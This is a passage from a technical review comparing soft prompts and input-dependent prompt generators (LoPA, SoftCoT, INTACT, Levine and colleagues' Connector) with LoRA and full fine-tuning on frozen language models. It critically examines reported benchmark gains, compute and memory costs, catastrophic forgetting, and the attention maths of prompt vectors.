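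The comparison with T0++ shows that one frozen system can match one fine-tuned system, but not how much accuracy a developer gives up by leaving a given model's weights alone. The results don't include a fine-tuned copy of J1-Large, which would be needed to measure this. The generator would have been a poor substitute for fine-tuning if that copy had scored 66, but the better method if it had scored 60.

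The frozen model's 0.3-point lead is also fragile. T0++ did better on 21 of the 34 test sets in the average, worse on 12 and the same on one. The frozen model leads on average because of a few very large wins, including 95.9 against 75.7 on IMDB film reviews. T0++'s score there is odd, given that it got 97.4 on Amazon reviews. Without IMDB, T0++ leads by 61.2 to 60.9.

One omission, however, helped T0++. Levine and colleagues left out DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset on which T0++ scored 33.3 and the frozen model 98.8, because they suspected that T0++ had never trained on it. Including it would have widened the frozen model's lead to 63.0 against 60.8. Leaving it out was fairer, but the difference shows that the average depends a lot on individual datasets.

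The same paper also compares a constant soft prompt with fine-tuning, on questions that a model answers using retrieved Wikipedia passages. A frozen 17-billion-weight model answered 51.6% of questions correctly, about the same as the 51.4% for a fine-tuned T5-Large with the same search system. T5-Large has under a billion weights, and the frozen 7-billion-weight model, J1-Large, reached only 49.9%, so these results suggest that a frozen model must be much larger to match a fine-tuned one. But J1-Large also beat Retro, a fine-tuned model of 7.5 billion weights, by 48.8% to 45.5% with roughly the same passages. The underlying models again differ in these comparisons.

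### Comparisons on the same model

The experiment that Levine and colleagues lacked appears in *Prompt Tuning Strikes Back*, where Jain, Reps and colleagues (2024) trained input-dependent prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same base models. Their generator, LoPA, computes

P(x) = S ∘ sigmoid(U(x)V(x)ᵀ).

S is a constant soft prompt, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A small frozen encoder processes the input, and two trained networks on top of it produce the thin matrices U(x) and V(x). The sigmoid function maps every number to between 0 and 1, so the input can only shrink entries of the constant prompt, each by a different amount.

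The thin matrices also save parameters. For ten prompt vectors of width 1,024, a generator like IDPG outputs 10,240 numbers. LoPA outputs 4 × (10 + 1,024) = 4,136 when U and V are four columns wide. On RoBERTa-Large, LoPA had 1.6 million trained parameters, compared with 2.4 million for LoRA and 2.9 million for Jain and colleagues' version of IDPG.

The experiments covered six language-understanding tasks from GLUE on RoBERTa-Large and three coding tasks on six other models. The coding tasks were completing Python functions, predicting a function's output, and predicting an input from the output. The table shows the average of their scores.

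| Method | GLUE | Coding, four models up to 3.8 billion weights | Coding, two models of 7 and 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.3 | Out of memory |
| LoRA | 91.3 | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| LoPA | 90.5 | 37.8 | 45.9 |
| IDPG, input only | 85.2 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Prompt tuning | 61.9 | 32.4 | 37.3 |

LoPA beat LoRA in 11 of 24 comparisons and full fine-tuning in 5 of the 12 coding comparisons. Many of these differences are small. Two of the coding tasks have only a few hundred test problems each, so chance could move a score by two or three points. LoPA's largest loss is probably not due to chance. On Microsoft's Phi-3, it scored 44.4 at completing functions, compared with 54.0 for full fine-tuning.

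The comparison with LoRA is more trustworthy than the comparison with other soft prompts. Jain and colleagues trained prompt tuning with a learning rate of 0.0001, while Lester and colleagues had used 0.3, so the constant prompt may have barely changed during training. IDPG had the same low rate, and LoPA had a rate ten times higher on the coding tasks. LoPA's 29-point lead over prompt tuning on GLUE is therefore weak evidence for the value of reading the input.

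Soft prompts can also make a model worse. The two largest models averaged 39.6 on coding with no training, slightly higher than with IDPG or prompt tuning. Jain and colleagues suspect overfitting, because IDPG had 32 million trained parameters on these models and some tasks had only a few hundred training examples.

Constant prompts also matched LoRA in a recent test on images. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Apple, adapts the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in 20 kinds of specialised pictures, using ten labelled images of each kind. One to three trained vectors, placed between the image and the text, averaged 14.2 out of 100. The best of six LoRAs had the same average but about 24,000 times as many trained parameters.

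Although the averages are equal, individual results differ widely. LoRA scored higher on aerial images (20.2 against 9.0), while the soft prompt scored higher on sports (13.8 against 9.6). Each figure comes from a single run, and scores varied by 20 to 28% between runs. On a second model, Gemma-4-12B, soft prompts beat the untrained model by only 0.8 points on average.

### What each method costs

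The table gives rough resource requirements for a model with 7 billion weights and embeddings 4,096 numbers wide. The figures are based on four bytes per number and the Adam optimiser, which keeps two extra numbers for each trained weight. The LoRA column uses the size of Jain and colleagues' LoRA for a 7-billion-weight coding model.

| Cost | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | One prompt of 400 vectors | Levine and colleagues' generator |
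|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | 7 billion | 12 million | 1.6 million | 25 million |
| Optimiser memory | 56 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.01 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Storage | 28 GB | 47 MB | 7 MB | 100 MB, plus 440 MB for the encoder |
| Positions used per input | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Freezing the model's weights removes nearly all of the optimiser's memory use during training, and LoRA gives most of the same saving. *Customising General Large Language Models for Specialised Emotion Recognition Tasks* (2023) cites Hu and colleagues' finding that LoRA needed a third of the memory of full fine-tuning on GPT-3. Jain and colleagues did not have enough memory on two 40 GB processors to fully fine-tune their two largest models, but they could train them with either LoRA or LoPA.

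LoRA and soft prompts differ less in memory use, because both must store intermediate results for the backward pass. In *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026), prefix tuning needed 10.7 GB and LoRA 14.2 GB, with almost equal accuracy (0.978 and 0.981). PromptEmbedder's reported saving of 36 to 40% is somewhat larger.

Liu and colleagues use a standard estimate that a decoder-only model with N weights takes about 2N operations to process a token and 6N to train on it. About 2N of the training operations compute gradients for the weights, which a frozen model does not need, so training a prompt takes about 4N per token. However, prompt vectors count as tokens too. For a 600-token example, full fine-tuning takes about 3,600N operations. Training a soft prompt of 400 vectors on the same example involves 1,000 tokens and takes about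 4,000N, so a long prompt can cancel the saving.

Neither prefix tuning nor LoRA was consistently faster to train. On LLaMA2-7B, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports 8.2 training steps per second for LoRA and 6.3 for prefix tuning, but on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, prefix tuning was faster, at 7.9 against 6.5. In the cancer study, prefix tuning took 8,517 seconds and LoRA took 3,434. The study attributes the difference to the added positions, which slow the computation. A simpler explanation is that prefix tuning made three passes through the training data and LoRA made one. Each prefix tuning pass took about 2,840 seconds, less than LoRA's single pass.

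Soft prompts and LoRAs both take up very little storage compared with the model. Liu and colleagues' method trains vectors that rescale the model's internal values. It needs 4.2 MB per task, so about 10,000 tasks would take up as much space as the 41.5 GB model. Levine and colleagues' prompt generator is larger than these vectors, but one copy covers 55 datasets.

Soft prompts have lost some of their advantage in serving different tasks in one batch. *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system that keeps LoRAs separate and serves thousands of them at once. Jain and colleagues point out that soft prompts still differ because a user can compute one on their own machine and send it with the request, so the server needs no task-specific parts.

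Levine and colleagues estimate that their method adds about 1% to inference time. This is plausible for the generator alone, but J1-Large also has to process 400 more positions, which for a 600-token input means two-thirds more work before it begins its answer. Full fine-tuning and merged LoRA add no inference time.

The frozen system needs more computation than T0++, even though it is smaller. An encoder-decoder model processes each token with only about half of its weights, so T0++ needs about 11 billion operations per token and J1-Large 14 billion. With the 400 extra positions, J1-Large does about twice as much computation as T0++ on a 600-token input. Levine and colleagues' two-pass method, which runs the frozen model twice on each question, doubles the computation again. A company can save memory, however, by hosting one model for both general use and the 55 datasets instead of two.

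*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also lists the memory used by stored keys and values as a drawback of soft prompts. In J1-Large, which has 32 layers, 400 positions take up about 210 MB per request at two bytes per number. A server can compute the keys and values for a constant prompt once and reuse them for every request, but it has to recompute them for a generated prompt, which differs for each input. If the generated prompt comes first, the server also has to recompute the keys and values for any fixed instructions after it, since they depend on the prompt.

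The 400 vectors fill almost a fifth of J1-Large's 2,048-token context window. They would fill only 0.3% of the window in a newer model that accepts 128,000 tokens. Later methods also use far fewer vectors, with ten in LoPA and one to three in the image study.

**Changing models.** A developer who replaces the frozen model usually has to train the prompt again. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that soft prompts fit their original model so closely that they tend to work badly on others. In the image study, moving the prompts unchanged to the newer Qwen3.5-9B still raised the score by 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 on the original model.

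Wang and colleagues also describe a privacy problem, which ordinary fine-tuning shares. Training needs the model and the data on the same machine, so either the customer gives the company its private data or the company gives the customer its model. To avoid this, they train the prompt on a small imitation of the model, then use public data to adapt the prompt to the large model.

The number of trained parameters is a poor summary of a method's efficiency, because training fewer parameters does not always reduce memory use or speed up inference. Belanec and colleagues propose a score that also includes inference speed and training memory.

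### Forgetting and adding new tasks

Levine and colleagues give two further arguments for freezing the weights. First, fine-tuning on some tasks can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Freezing prevents this because the weights don't change. Second, a frozen model is easier to extend. Adding a task to a fine-tuned model may harm its performance on earlier tasks, so the developer has to retrain it on all of them together, while adding an external component to a frozen model leaves the existing components unchanged.

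The first argument applies to the frozen model only when no prompt is attached. *Your Model Already Knows* includes an experiment in which a frozen model controls a robot. On a task the model already performed competently, the soft prompt overrode its behaviour, whereas LoRA improved it. Levine and colleagues' generator will likewise produce 400 vectors for any input, even one unlike its training data. Somebody has to decide when to switch the generator off, and Levine and colleagues did not test what happens if that decision is wrong.

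Developers can also switch off a LoRA if they have kept it separate from the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* lists fast swapping between adapters as a benefit of methods like LoRA. In the image study, the model lost 35% of its accuracy on general questions about pictures with the LoRA that matched the soft prompt at finding objects, and 56% with a larger LoRA. The soft prompt caused no loss, but only because the researchers removed it for that test and left the LoRA on. This comparison is uneven, since neither method would cause any loss if both were removed. The results do not include a score with the soft prompt attached.

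LoRA did not always cause forgetting, even while attached to the model. In the same study, a small LoRA trained on one kind of image changed accuracy at locating described objects by 0.01 points.

The argument about adding tasks has a similar gap. Levine and colleagues' generator uses the same 25 million parameters for all 55 datasets, so training it further on a 56th could damage its prompts for the other 55, just as further fine-tuning could damage T0++. Components trained separately for each task cannot interfere with one another, so a second generator would avoid this problem, but the system would then need a way to choose between the two generators.

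Adding a task without freezing everything can also be cheap. Liu and colleagues adapted T0, a close relative of T0++, to a single new dataset in about half an hour on one processor, for about $2. The vectors they trained are also separate from the original weights.

The strongest challenge to the forgetting argument comes from research on fine-tuning itself. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that full fine-tuning on example answers often forgets very little if the developer chooses the learning rate and batch size carefully. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the highest score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues chose theirs for the new task and the old abilities together, by maximising

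(change in accuracy on the new task) + (change in average accuracy on earlier abilities).

The main tests, on Qwen2.5-7B, covered earlier abilities in nine areas, including coding, mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. Two further tests repeated published experiments on Llama-3.1-8B in which fine-tuning had caused severe forgetting, and each measured five other abilities.

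| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | New task (points) | Earlier abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 0.00005 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 0.000005 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
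| Qwen2.5-7B, chemistry | 0.00003 | 16 | +34.6 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 0.00002 | 16 | +28.5 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bar exam | 0.00005 | 16 | +23.3 | −9.9 |

Gentler training eliminated the forgetting of general knowledge and improved performance on the new task. For instruction following, it avoided almost all of the loss but reduced the gain on the new task by about four points. The pattern was similar for chemistry on Qwen2.5-7B, where choosing settings only by performance on the new task would have increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1 points.

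The bar exam is the exception, because even with the best settings the model lost 19 points in mathematics and 23 in following instructions, though its general knowledge barely changed. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss to two points, the gain on the exam fell from 23.3 points to 7.3. A different training method, in which the model learns from its own answers with the correct ones as a guide, did better, gaining 26.7 points on the exam but still losing 5.4 elsewhere.

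These results weaken the case for frozen models but do not settle it. Levine and colleagues did not measure how much T0++ had forgotten, and much of the forgetting that researchers have reported since may come from poor settings. However, Joshi and colleagues did not test soft prompts, and they leave LoRA an open question.

Careful fine-tuning also requires the developer to test the old abilities in order to protect them, a step that freezing the weights avoids. Joshi and colleagues found that testing three of the nine areas was enough to pick the same settings as testing all nine, and that a simple search found good settings after four training runs instead of 21. They also looked for warning signs that would not require such tests, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that worked. A developer can therefore protect only the abilities that are measured, or those that decline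 along with them, whereas removing the prompt from a frozen model restores all the old abilities.

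## Generators that read the frozen model's own hidden states

Levine and colleagues' generator for 55 datasets starts with a separate T5 encoder. This encoder extracts the meaning of an input, and then the frozen model, which is more than 60 times larger, does the same work again. A generator can avoid this duplication by using hidden states that the frozen model has already computed. These states also reflect how this particular model represents the input, which is information a separate encoder doesn't have.

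IDPG's prompt generator took only one vector from the frozen RoBERTa as input. Later designs use the hidden states at every position and work with models that generate text.

### The Connector

In one such design from the same 2022 paper, Levine and colleagues run the frozen J1-Large on a question, and a trained network called the Connector turns the last layer's hidden states into vectors that the first layer can process. The frozen model then runs again on those vectors. The Connector produces one vector for every position, and these replace the token embeddings instead of being added to the text as a short prompt. The result is in effect a 64-layer model made of two copies of the 32-layer model with a small trained network between them.

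The Connector has one or two transformer layers, each with about 200 million trained weights. Before training it on questions, Levine and colleagues trained it to help the two frozen copies predict ordinary text, using up to 3% of J1-Large's original training data.

The two-pass system answered 26.0% of the test questions in Natural Questions correctly, compared with 21.6% for prompt tuning. Natural Questions is a set of general-knowledge questions, which the model had to answer without looking anything up. Another version sent text instead of vectors from the first pass to the second. The model wrote 16 candidate answers, then answered the question again with the candidates in its input. This version scored 23.4%.

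The 4.4-point gain over prompt tuning could come from the Connector's 400 million trained weights or from the second pass. Shorter training runs, scored on development data, distinguish between these two explanations.

| System | Passes through the frozen model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 1 | 17.1 |
| Connector after the frozen model | 1 | 17.3 |
| Connector before the frozen model | 1 | 18.6 |
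| Connector between passes, no training on ordinary text | 2 | 18.7 |
| Connector between passes | 2 | 20.8 |
| Prompt tuning on a 17-billion-weight model | 1 | 22.1 |

Putting the Connector in front of a single pass gained 1.5 points, and the second pass gained another 2.2. Without the training on ordinary text, two passes did no better than one pass with a Connector that had received that training.

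The gain in accuracy was roughly in line with the extra computation. Two passes through a 7-billion-weight model take about as much computation as one pass through a 14-billion-weight model, so the second pass used about 70% of the additional computation that the 17-billion-weight model needs. The two-pass system made up 74% of the difference in accuracy between the 7-billion-weight and 17-billion-weight models.

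Levine and colleagues also looked at the questions that the prompt-tuned model got wrong in all 64 attempts, which were just over half of the development set. The version that passed text between runs answered 3.8% of them correctly, and the Connector 12%.

### SoftCoT

Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) uses the term implicit reasoning for when a model carries out the steps in its hidden states and writes only the answer. In SoftCoT and INTACT, which combine the two, a generator supplies a few vectors and the frozen model then writes out its reasoning as usual.

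*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes the hidden states from a different model, called the assistant. When the frozen model is Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant is a smaller frozen model, Llama-3.2-1B. The assistant processes an instruction, the question and a few placeholder tokens. A single layer, the only part trained, converts the assistant's hidden states at the placeholders to the larger model's width. The resulting four vectors follow the question in the larger model's input.

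The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the average over five reasoning benchmarks including GSM8K.

| System | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a step-by-step instruction | 79.6 | 68.2 | 83.7 | 70.3 |
| The same with untrained placeholders | 80.0 | 68.5 | 84.1 | 70.6 |
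| The same with the assistant's hints as text | 80.8 | 69.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 |
| SoftCoT | 81.0 | 70.5 | 85.8 | 75.1 |
| LoRA | 75.7 | – | 81.8 | – |

On Llama, most of the gain required no training. Having the assistant model write 24 tokens of hints in ordinary text raised the average by 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for SoftCoT. On Qwen, SoftCoT beat the text hints by 3.4 points, but nine-tenths of that difference came from two benchmarks. On one of them, the yes-or-no benchmark StrategyQA, the frozen Qwen scored 49.7, no better than guessing. A trained prompt might raise such a score just by getting the model to give a definite answer.

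On GSM8K with Qwen, the assistant's size hardly affected the score, which was 85.76, 85.81 and 85.84 with assistants of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Xu and colleagues did not compare SoftCoT with a learned constant prompt, so it is unclear whether the four vectors needed to depend on the question. On the newer Qwen3-8B, which already scored 91.9 on GSM8K, SoftCoT added 0.6 points.

### A generator as large as the frozen model

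In *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) give the generator more of the frozen model's internal state by passing it the stored keys and values from every layer. The generator is a complete copy of the frozen model, Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion weights. The researchers train the whole copy on about 200 billion tokens of ordinary text, without task-specific training.

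Gemma's GSM8K score rose from 21.4 to 31.4 with 64 generated vectors and to 26.8 with 32. It scored 22.4 with 32 constant vectors, but this constant-prefix control is probably weak. The constant vectors made Gemma worse at predicting ordinary text than it was with no extra vectors, which suggests that their training went badly.

In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that the generator had a lot of extra training while the Gemma baseline had none. They rebuilt the system around two smaller models. For their baseline, they used no generator and instead trained the model's own weights, together with 16 constant vectors, on the same text.

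With GPT-2, this baseline averaged 48.1 over five benchmarks, compared with 44.8 for the frozen model and its generator. With Qwen-3, the baseline averaged 40.7 and the frozen model with its generator 42.8. A version that passed the generator's keys and values to every layer of the frozen model reached 47.2. When the researchers then trained the systems for GSM8K, however, the baseline scored well above both frozen designs.

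Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that a second model mostly adds computation, and inefficiently. Their baseline changes the model's weights, so it tests whether freezing the model is worthwhile, not whether a frozen model needs a different prompt for each input.

### How INTACT builds a prompt

Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026), in *INTACT*, use a generator with only 107 million weights. It produces four blocks of four vectors, and the frozen model processes each block before the generator produces the next. For a question of 60 tokens, the procedure is:

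1. The frozen model processes the question, which gives 60 hidden states at its last layer.
2. The generator turns these states into four vectors, which go after the question.
3. The frozen model processes the four new positions. The generator takes all 64 hidden states and produces the second block.
4. Two more rounds extend the input from 68 positions to 72 and then 76, made up of 60 tokens and 16 vectors.
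5. The frozen model writes its reasoning and answer as text, without using the generator again.

The generator's first layer converts the hidden states to vectors of width 1,024. Four learned queries then collect information from these vectors through cross-attention, as in Levine and colleagues' generator, and exchange it through self-attention. These two steps run six times, and a final layer then converts the four resulting vectors to the frozen model's width. The four blocks have separate queries but share all other generator weights.

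Because the blocks come after the question, the frozen model needs to process only the new vectors in each round. On Llama-3.2-3B, building the whole prompt took 127.5 milliseconds, about as long as generating eight tokens.

On Qwen2.5-3B, widening the block raised the GSM8K score up to four vectors, but eight vectors lowered it. The frozen model alone scored 77.6, while blocks of one, two, four and eight vectors gave scores of 73.7, 78.0, 78.8 and 73.7, respectively.

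### How INTACT trains the generator

The main experiments use GSM8K-Aug, a collection of 385,000 maths problems whose solutions are short calculations. For example, a problem might ask how many eggs go into each omelette if a café buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs, breaks 4 and divides the rest equally among 7 omelettes. The solution would be 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 4 = 56, 56 ÷ 7 = 8.

To train the first block, Tire and colleagues compare the frozen model's predictions in two contexts. Both start with the question, followed by the written step "5 × 12 = 60" in one and the first block in the other. The rest of the solution follows in both, and training adjusts the generator until the model predicts that text equally well in either context. The block then has the same effect as the written step, although its vectors need not resemble the words. Next, the first two blocks replace the first two steps, leaving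 only "56 ÷ 7 = 8" and the answer as text.

The training compares the predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's distribution over the next token after the written steps and q is its distribution after the blocks, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible tokens.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 after the written step and 0.6 after the block, and gives the remainder to one other token. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero when the two distributions match. The distillation loss is the average over the tokens of the remaining solution u:

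L_sub = (1/|u|) Σₜ KL( p(· | x, z, u₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, v, u₍<t₎) ).

Here x is the question, z is the written steps, v is the blocks that replace them, and u₍<t₎ is the part of the solution before token t. The last step always stays as text, so a problem needs at least five steps to train all four blocks. Only 8% of the usable problems have that many, so Tire and colleagues sample them more often.

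**Preservation.** The distillation loss always gives the model the correct solution so far, so it cannot detect problems that arise when the model writes freely. A second loss deals with this. The frozen model writes its own solution ŷ after the complete prompt, and the loss compares its predictions with those it would make for the same text without the prompt:

L_pre = (1/|ŷ|) Σₜ KL( p(· | x, ŷ₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, v, ŷ₍<t₎) ).

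When all four blocks are in place, training minimises L_sub + βL_pre, with β around 0.3. The two losses partly conflict, because L_pre is lowest when the prompt has no effect. But L_pre keeps the generator from pushing the model into the terse style of the training solutions. Without L_pre, Qwen2.5-3B scored 42.9 on GSM8K instead of 78.8, and its average solution shrank from 246 tokens to 80.

**Reinforcement.** Tire and colleagues then train the generator on whether the final answers are correct. The frozen model writes eight solutions to a question, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training still changes only the generator, making solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

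If six of the eight solutions are correct, each wrong one has a negative advantage three times the size of a correct one's positive advantage. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing. Tire and colleagues therefore selected questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, which left between 1,473 and 1,906 of the 3,000 questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two training stages took less than 17 hours on one H100 processor.

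### INTACT and fine-tuning

Tire and colleagues compare INTACT with two versions of each model fine-tuned with LoRA. One was trained on GSM8K-Aug, whose solutions average about 31 tokens. The other was trained on Llama-Nemotron, a mixture of maths, science and code with full written solutions that average about 750 tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Frozen | INTACT | LoRA, short calculations | LoRA, full solutions |
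|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8 | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3 | 83.6 | 74.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 81.8 |

INTACT improved every frozen model, but whether it beat fine-tuning depended on the fine-tuning data. On Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning on short calculations lowered accuracy to 71.5, while fine-tuning on full solutions raised it to 82.9.

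The short calculations probably did harm because the model learned to imitate them and stopped producing the longer reasoning it was already good at. INTACT used the same calculations, but its frozen model kept writing in its own style. Such imitation may also explain why LoRA lowered GSM8K scores in the SoftCoT experiments. Xu and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, but unsuitable training solutions could have the same effect.

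The pattern reverses on the 1-billion-weight model, where the short calculations raised the score by 17.6 points and INTACT raised it by only 4.7. This model was poor at maths to begin with, so it had less ability to lose. Three other methods, which train a model to replace written reasoning with vectors, also beat INTACT at this size, scoring 55.6 to 57.3. On the 3-billion-weight Llama, the best of the three scored 70.0, well below INTACT.

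LoRA and INTACT each have an advantage in the comparison with full solutions. LoRA benefits from maths solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. INTACT was trained with reinforcement on correct answers, which neither LoRA version received and which raised its score on Llama-3.2-3B from 77.9 to 79.3. The short-calculation scores for the two smaller Llamas also come from another paper with its own test settings.

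### How much of the gain is formatting and stopping

INTACT's largest gain, 11.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, overstates the improvement in reasoning. Tire and colleagues gave the frozen model each question with no formatting around it. The model often kept writing after it answered, and it reached the 768-token limit on 97% of problems. The extra text lowered its score, presumably because the scoring program sometimes took a later number as the answer. With a limit of 384 tokens, it scored 76.3 instead of 72.3.

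Llama's chat template, the standard set of markers around a user's message, mostly fixes this. It shortened the frozen model's solutions from an average of 754 tokens to 186 and raised its score to 78.4. Formatting and stopping therefore account for up to 6.1 of the 11.3 points. On three other sets of maths problems, the template raised the average from 53.9 to 69.6, and INTACT reached 72.1.

The template raised Llama-3.2-1B from 44.0 to 47.3 but lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 75.8 to 71.6. Compared with each frozen Llama in its better-scoring format, INTACT gains 1.4 points for the smallest model, 3.5 for the middle one and 5.2 for the largest. The smallest model's score varied by about 1.3 points between training runs, so its gain could be due to chance.

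A better instruction might narrow the difference further. Xu and colleagues got 79.6 from the frozen Llama-3.1-8B by asking it to reason step by step. INTACT scored 82.3, only 2.7 points higher, when Tire and colleagues tested it with SoftCoT's evaluation settings. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different research groups.

The format also affects the claim that INTACT is faster. On Llama-3.2-3B, INTACT cut the average time per problem by 19%, from 4.18 to 3.39 seconds, because the model wrote 195 tokens instead of 261. With the chat template, the frozen model wrote only 172 tokens, though its answers were less accurate.

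### Constant prompts and prompts for the wrong question

A constant prompt can teach a model to format its answer and stop, so using one as a control helps separate these benefits from the value of adapting to the question. Tire and colleagues included this control for a second generator, which they trained for Llama-3.2-3B on the Llama-Nemotron mixture. They used this one generator for all twelve benchmarks, which cover three subjects. The constant prompt has 16 vectors and was trained with the same losses and rewards as the generator.

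| System | Mathematics | Science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 68.8 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Constant prefix | 70.9 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| INTACT | 71.1 | 73.6 | 61.6 |
| LoRA on the same data | 73.6 | 74.6 | 55.4 |

In mathematics, the constant prefix achieved 2.1 of INTACT's 2.3-point gain, so making the prompt depend on the question added only 0.2 points. The constant prefix achieved 7.2 of INTACT's 16.2-point gain in science and 5.9 of its 19.0-point gain in commonsense. INTACT's advantage in commonsense also grew during reinforcement, from 4.4 points to 13.1, even though the training data contained no commonsense questions.

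The constant prefix may have been undertrained if it used the generator's learning rate of 0.0001 or less, which is very low for a constant prompt. It still raised the science score by 7.2 points, but a better-tuned prefix might have scored closer to INTACT.

The frozen model's scores in science and commonsense also look low. On HellaSwag, where guessing among four options would give 25, it scored 32.4 and wrote about 776 tokens per question. INTACT scored 56.2 and used 60 positions, including its prompt. Tire and colleagues found an answer in 99.2% of the frozen model's responses, so missing answers do not explain its low score. But they compared chat templates only on maths, and a better format might have helped here too. INTACT's lead over the constant prefix is a safer measure than its lead over the frozen model, because training could have adapted both prompts to the format.

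INTACT came close to LoRA on science benchmarks and beat it by 6.2 points on commonsense benchmarks. That lead comes almost entirely from SocialIQA, a test about social situations, on which INTACT scored 64.3 and LoRA scored 46.7. On the other two commonsense benchmarks, each method won once, by 2.8 and 3.7 points.

Tire and colleagues also tampered with finished prompts. They used Llama-3.1-8B with the generator trained on GSM8K-Aug, before reinforcement.

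| Prompt | GSM8K | Three other maths sets | Tokens per GSM8K solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 53.9 | 754 |
| Made for the question | 84.4 | 72.1 | 269 |
| Same blocks in shuffled order | 77.0 | 67.3 | 438 |
| Made for another question | 70.9 | 64.5 | 513 |

Using a prompt made for another question cut the GSM8K score from 84.4 to 70.9, so the prompts contain information about particular questions. The drop does not measure how much that information normally helps, because the wrong prompt can also mislead the model, for example by suggesting numbers from a different problem. Some of the benefit does not depend on the question, since on the other maths sets the model still scored 10.6 points higher with the wrong prompt than with no prompt, and its solutions were shorter.

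These results would be consistent with the near tie between INTACT and the constant prefix in mathematics if the prompt contains the result of an early calculation that the frozen model would have got right anyway. The two tests used different models and training data, so they do not establish whether this explanation is correct.

### Do the model's own hidden states help?

The closest comparison between the two sources of hidden states tests INTACT and SoftCoT on Llama-3.1-8B with the same evaluation settings. INTACT scored 82.3 on GSM8K and SoftCoT scored 81.0. On the three other maths sets, INTACT averaged 70.0 and SoftCoT 69.0. INTACT's solutions were also shorter, at 192 tokens against 250, counting the prompt vectors. But INTACT trains a whole network instead of a single layer and adds reinforcement learning, so its lead of about one point is weak evidence that using the model's own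 states helps.

Tire and colleagues tested the effect of returning to the frozen model between blocks by retraining the generator so that every block depended only on the hidden states for the question. GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.4 to 82.4, and the average solution grew from 269 tokens to 767, as long as with no prompt. Producing all four blocks in one step gave an accuracy of 82.0 and an average of 522 tokens. The extra passes helped the model stop writing sooner more clearly than they improved accuracy. Each of these scores comes from one training run, and the full method averaged 83.7 over three runs, so the true loss of accuracy may be closer to one point.

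## What soft prompts can and cannot make a frozen model do

Soft prompts performed almost as well as fine-tuning on some tasks, such as choosing a label, and much worse on others, such as writing database queries. Theorists have tried to explain such differences by working out what a prompt can change inside a frozen model. Nearly all their results concern constant prompts.

### One attention layer

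Write eᵢⱼ for the score between positions i and j, which is the query at i times the key at j, divided by √d. Without a prompt, position i gives position j the share

Aᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(eᵢᵣ)

of its attention, where r runs over the tokens of the text. The layer's output at i is tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value at j.

Now add one prompt vector with value vₛ. Its score with position i is eᵢₛ, so it takes the share

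αᵢ = exp(eᵢₛ) / (exp(eᵢₛ) + Σᵣ exp(eᵢᵣ)).

The prompt adds a term to the denominator for every token but leaves the numerators alone. Each token's share therefore shrinks to (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢⱼ, and the output becomes

tᵢ′ = αᵢvₛ + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ.

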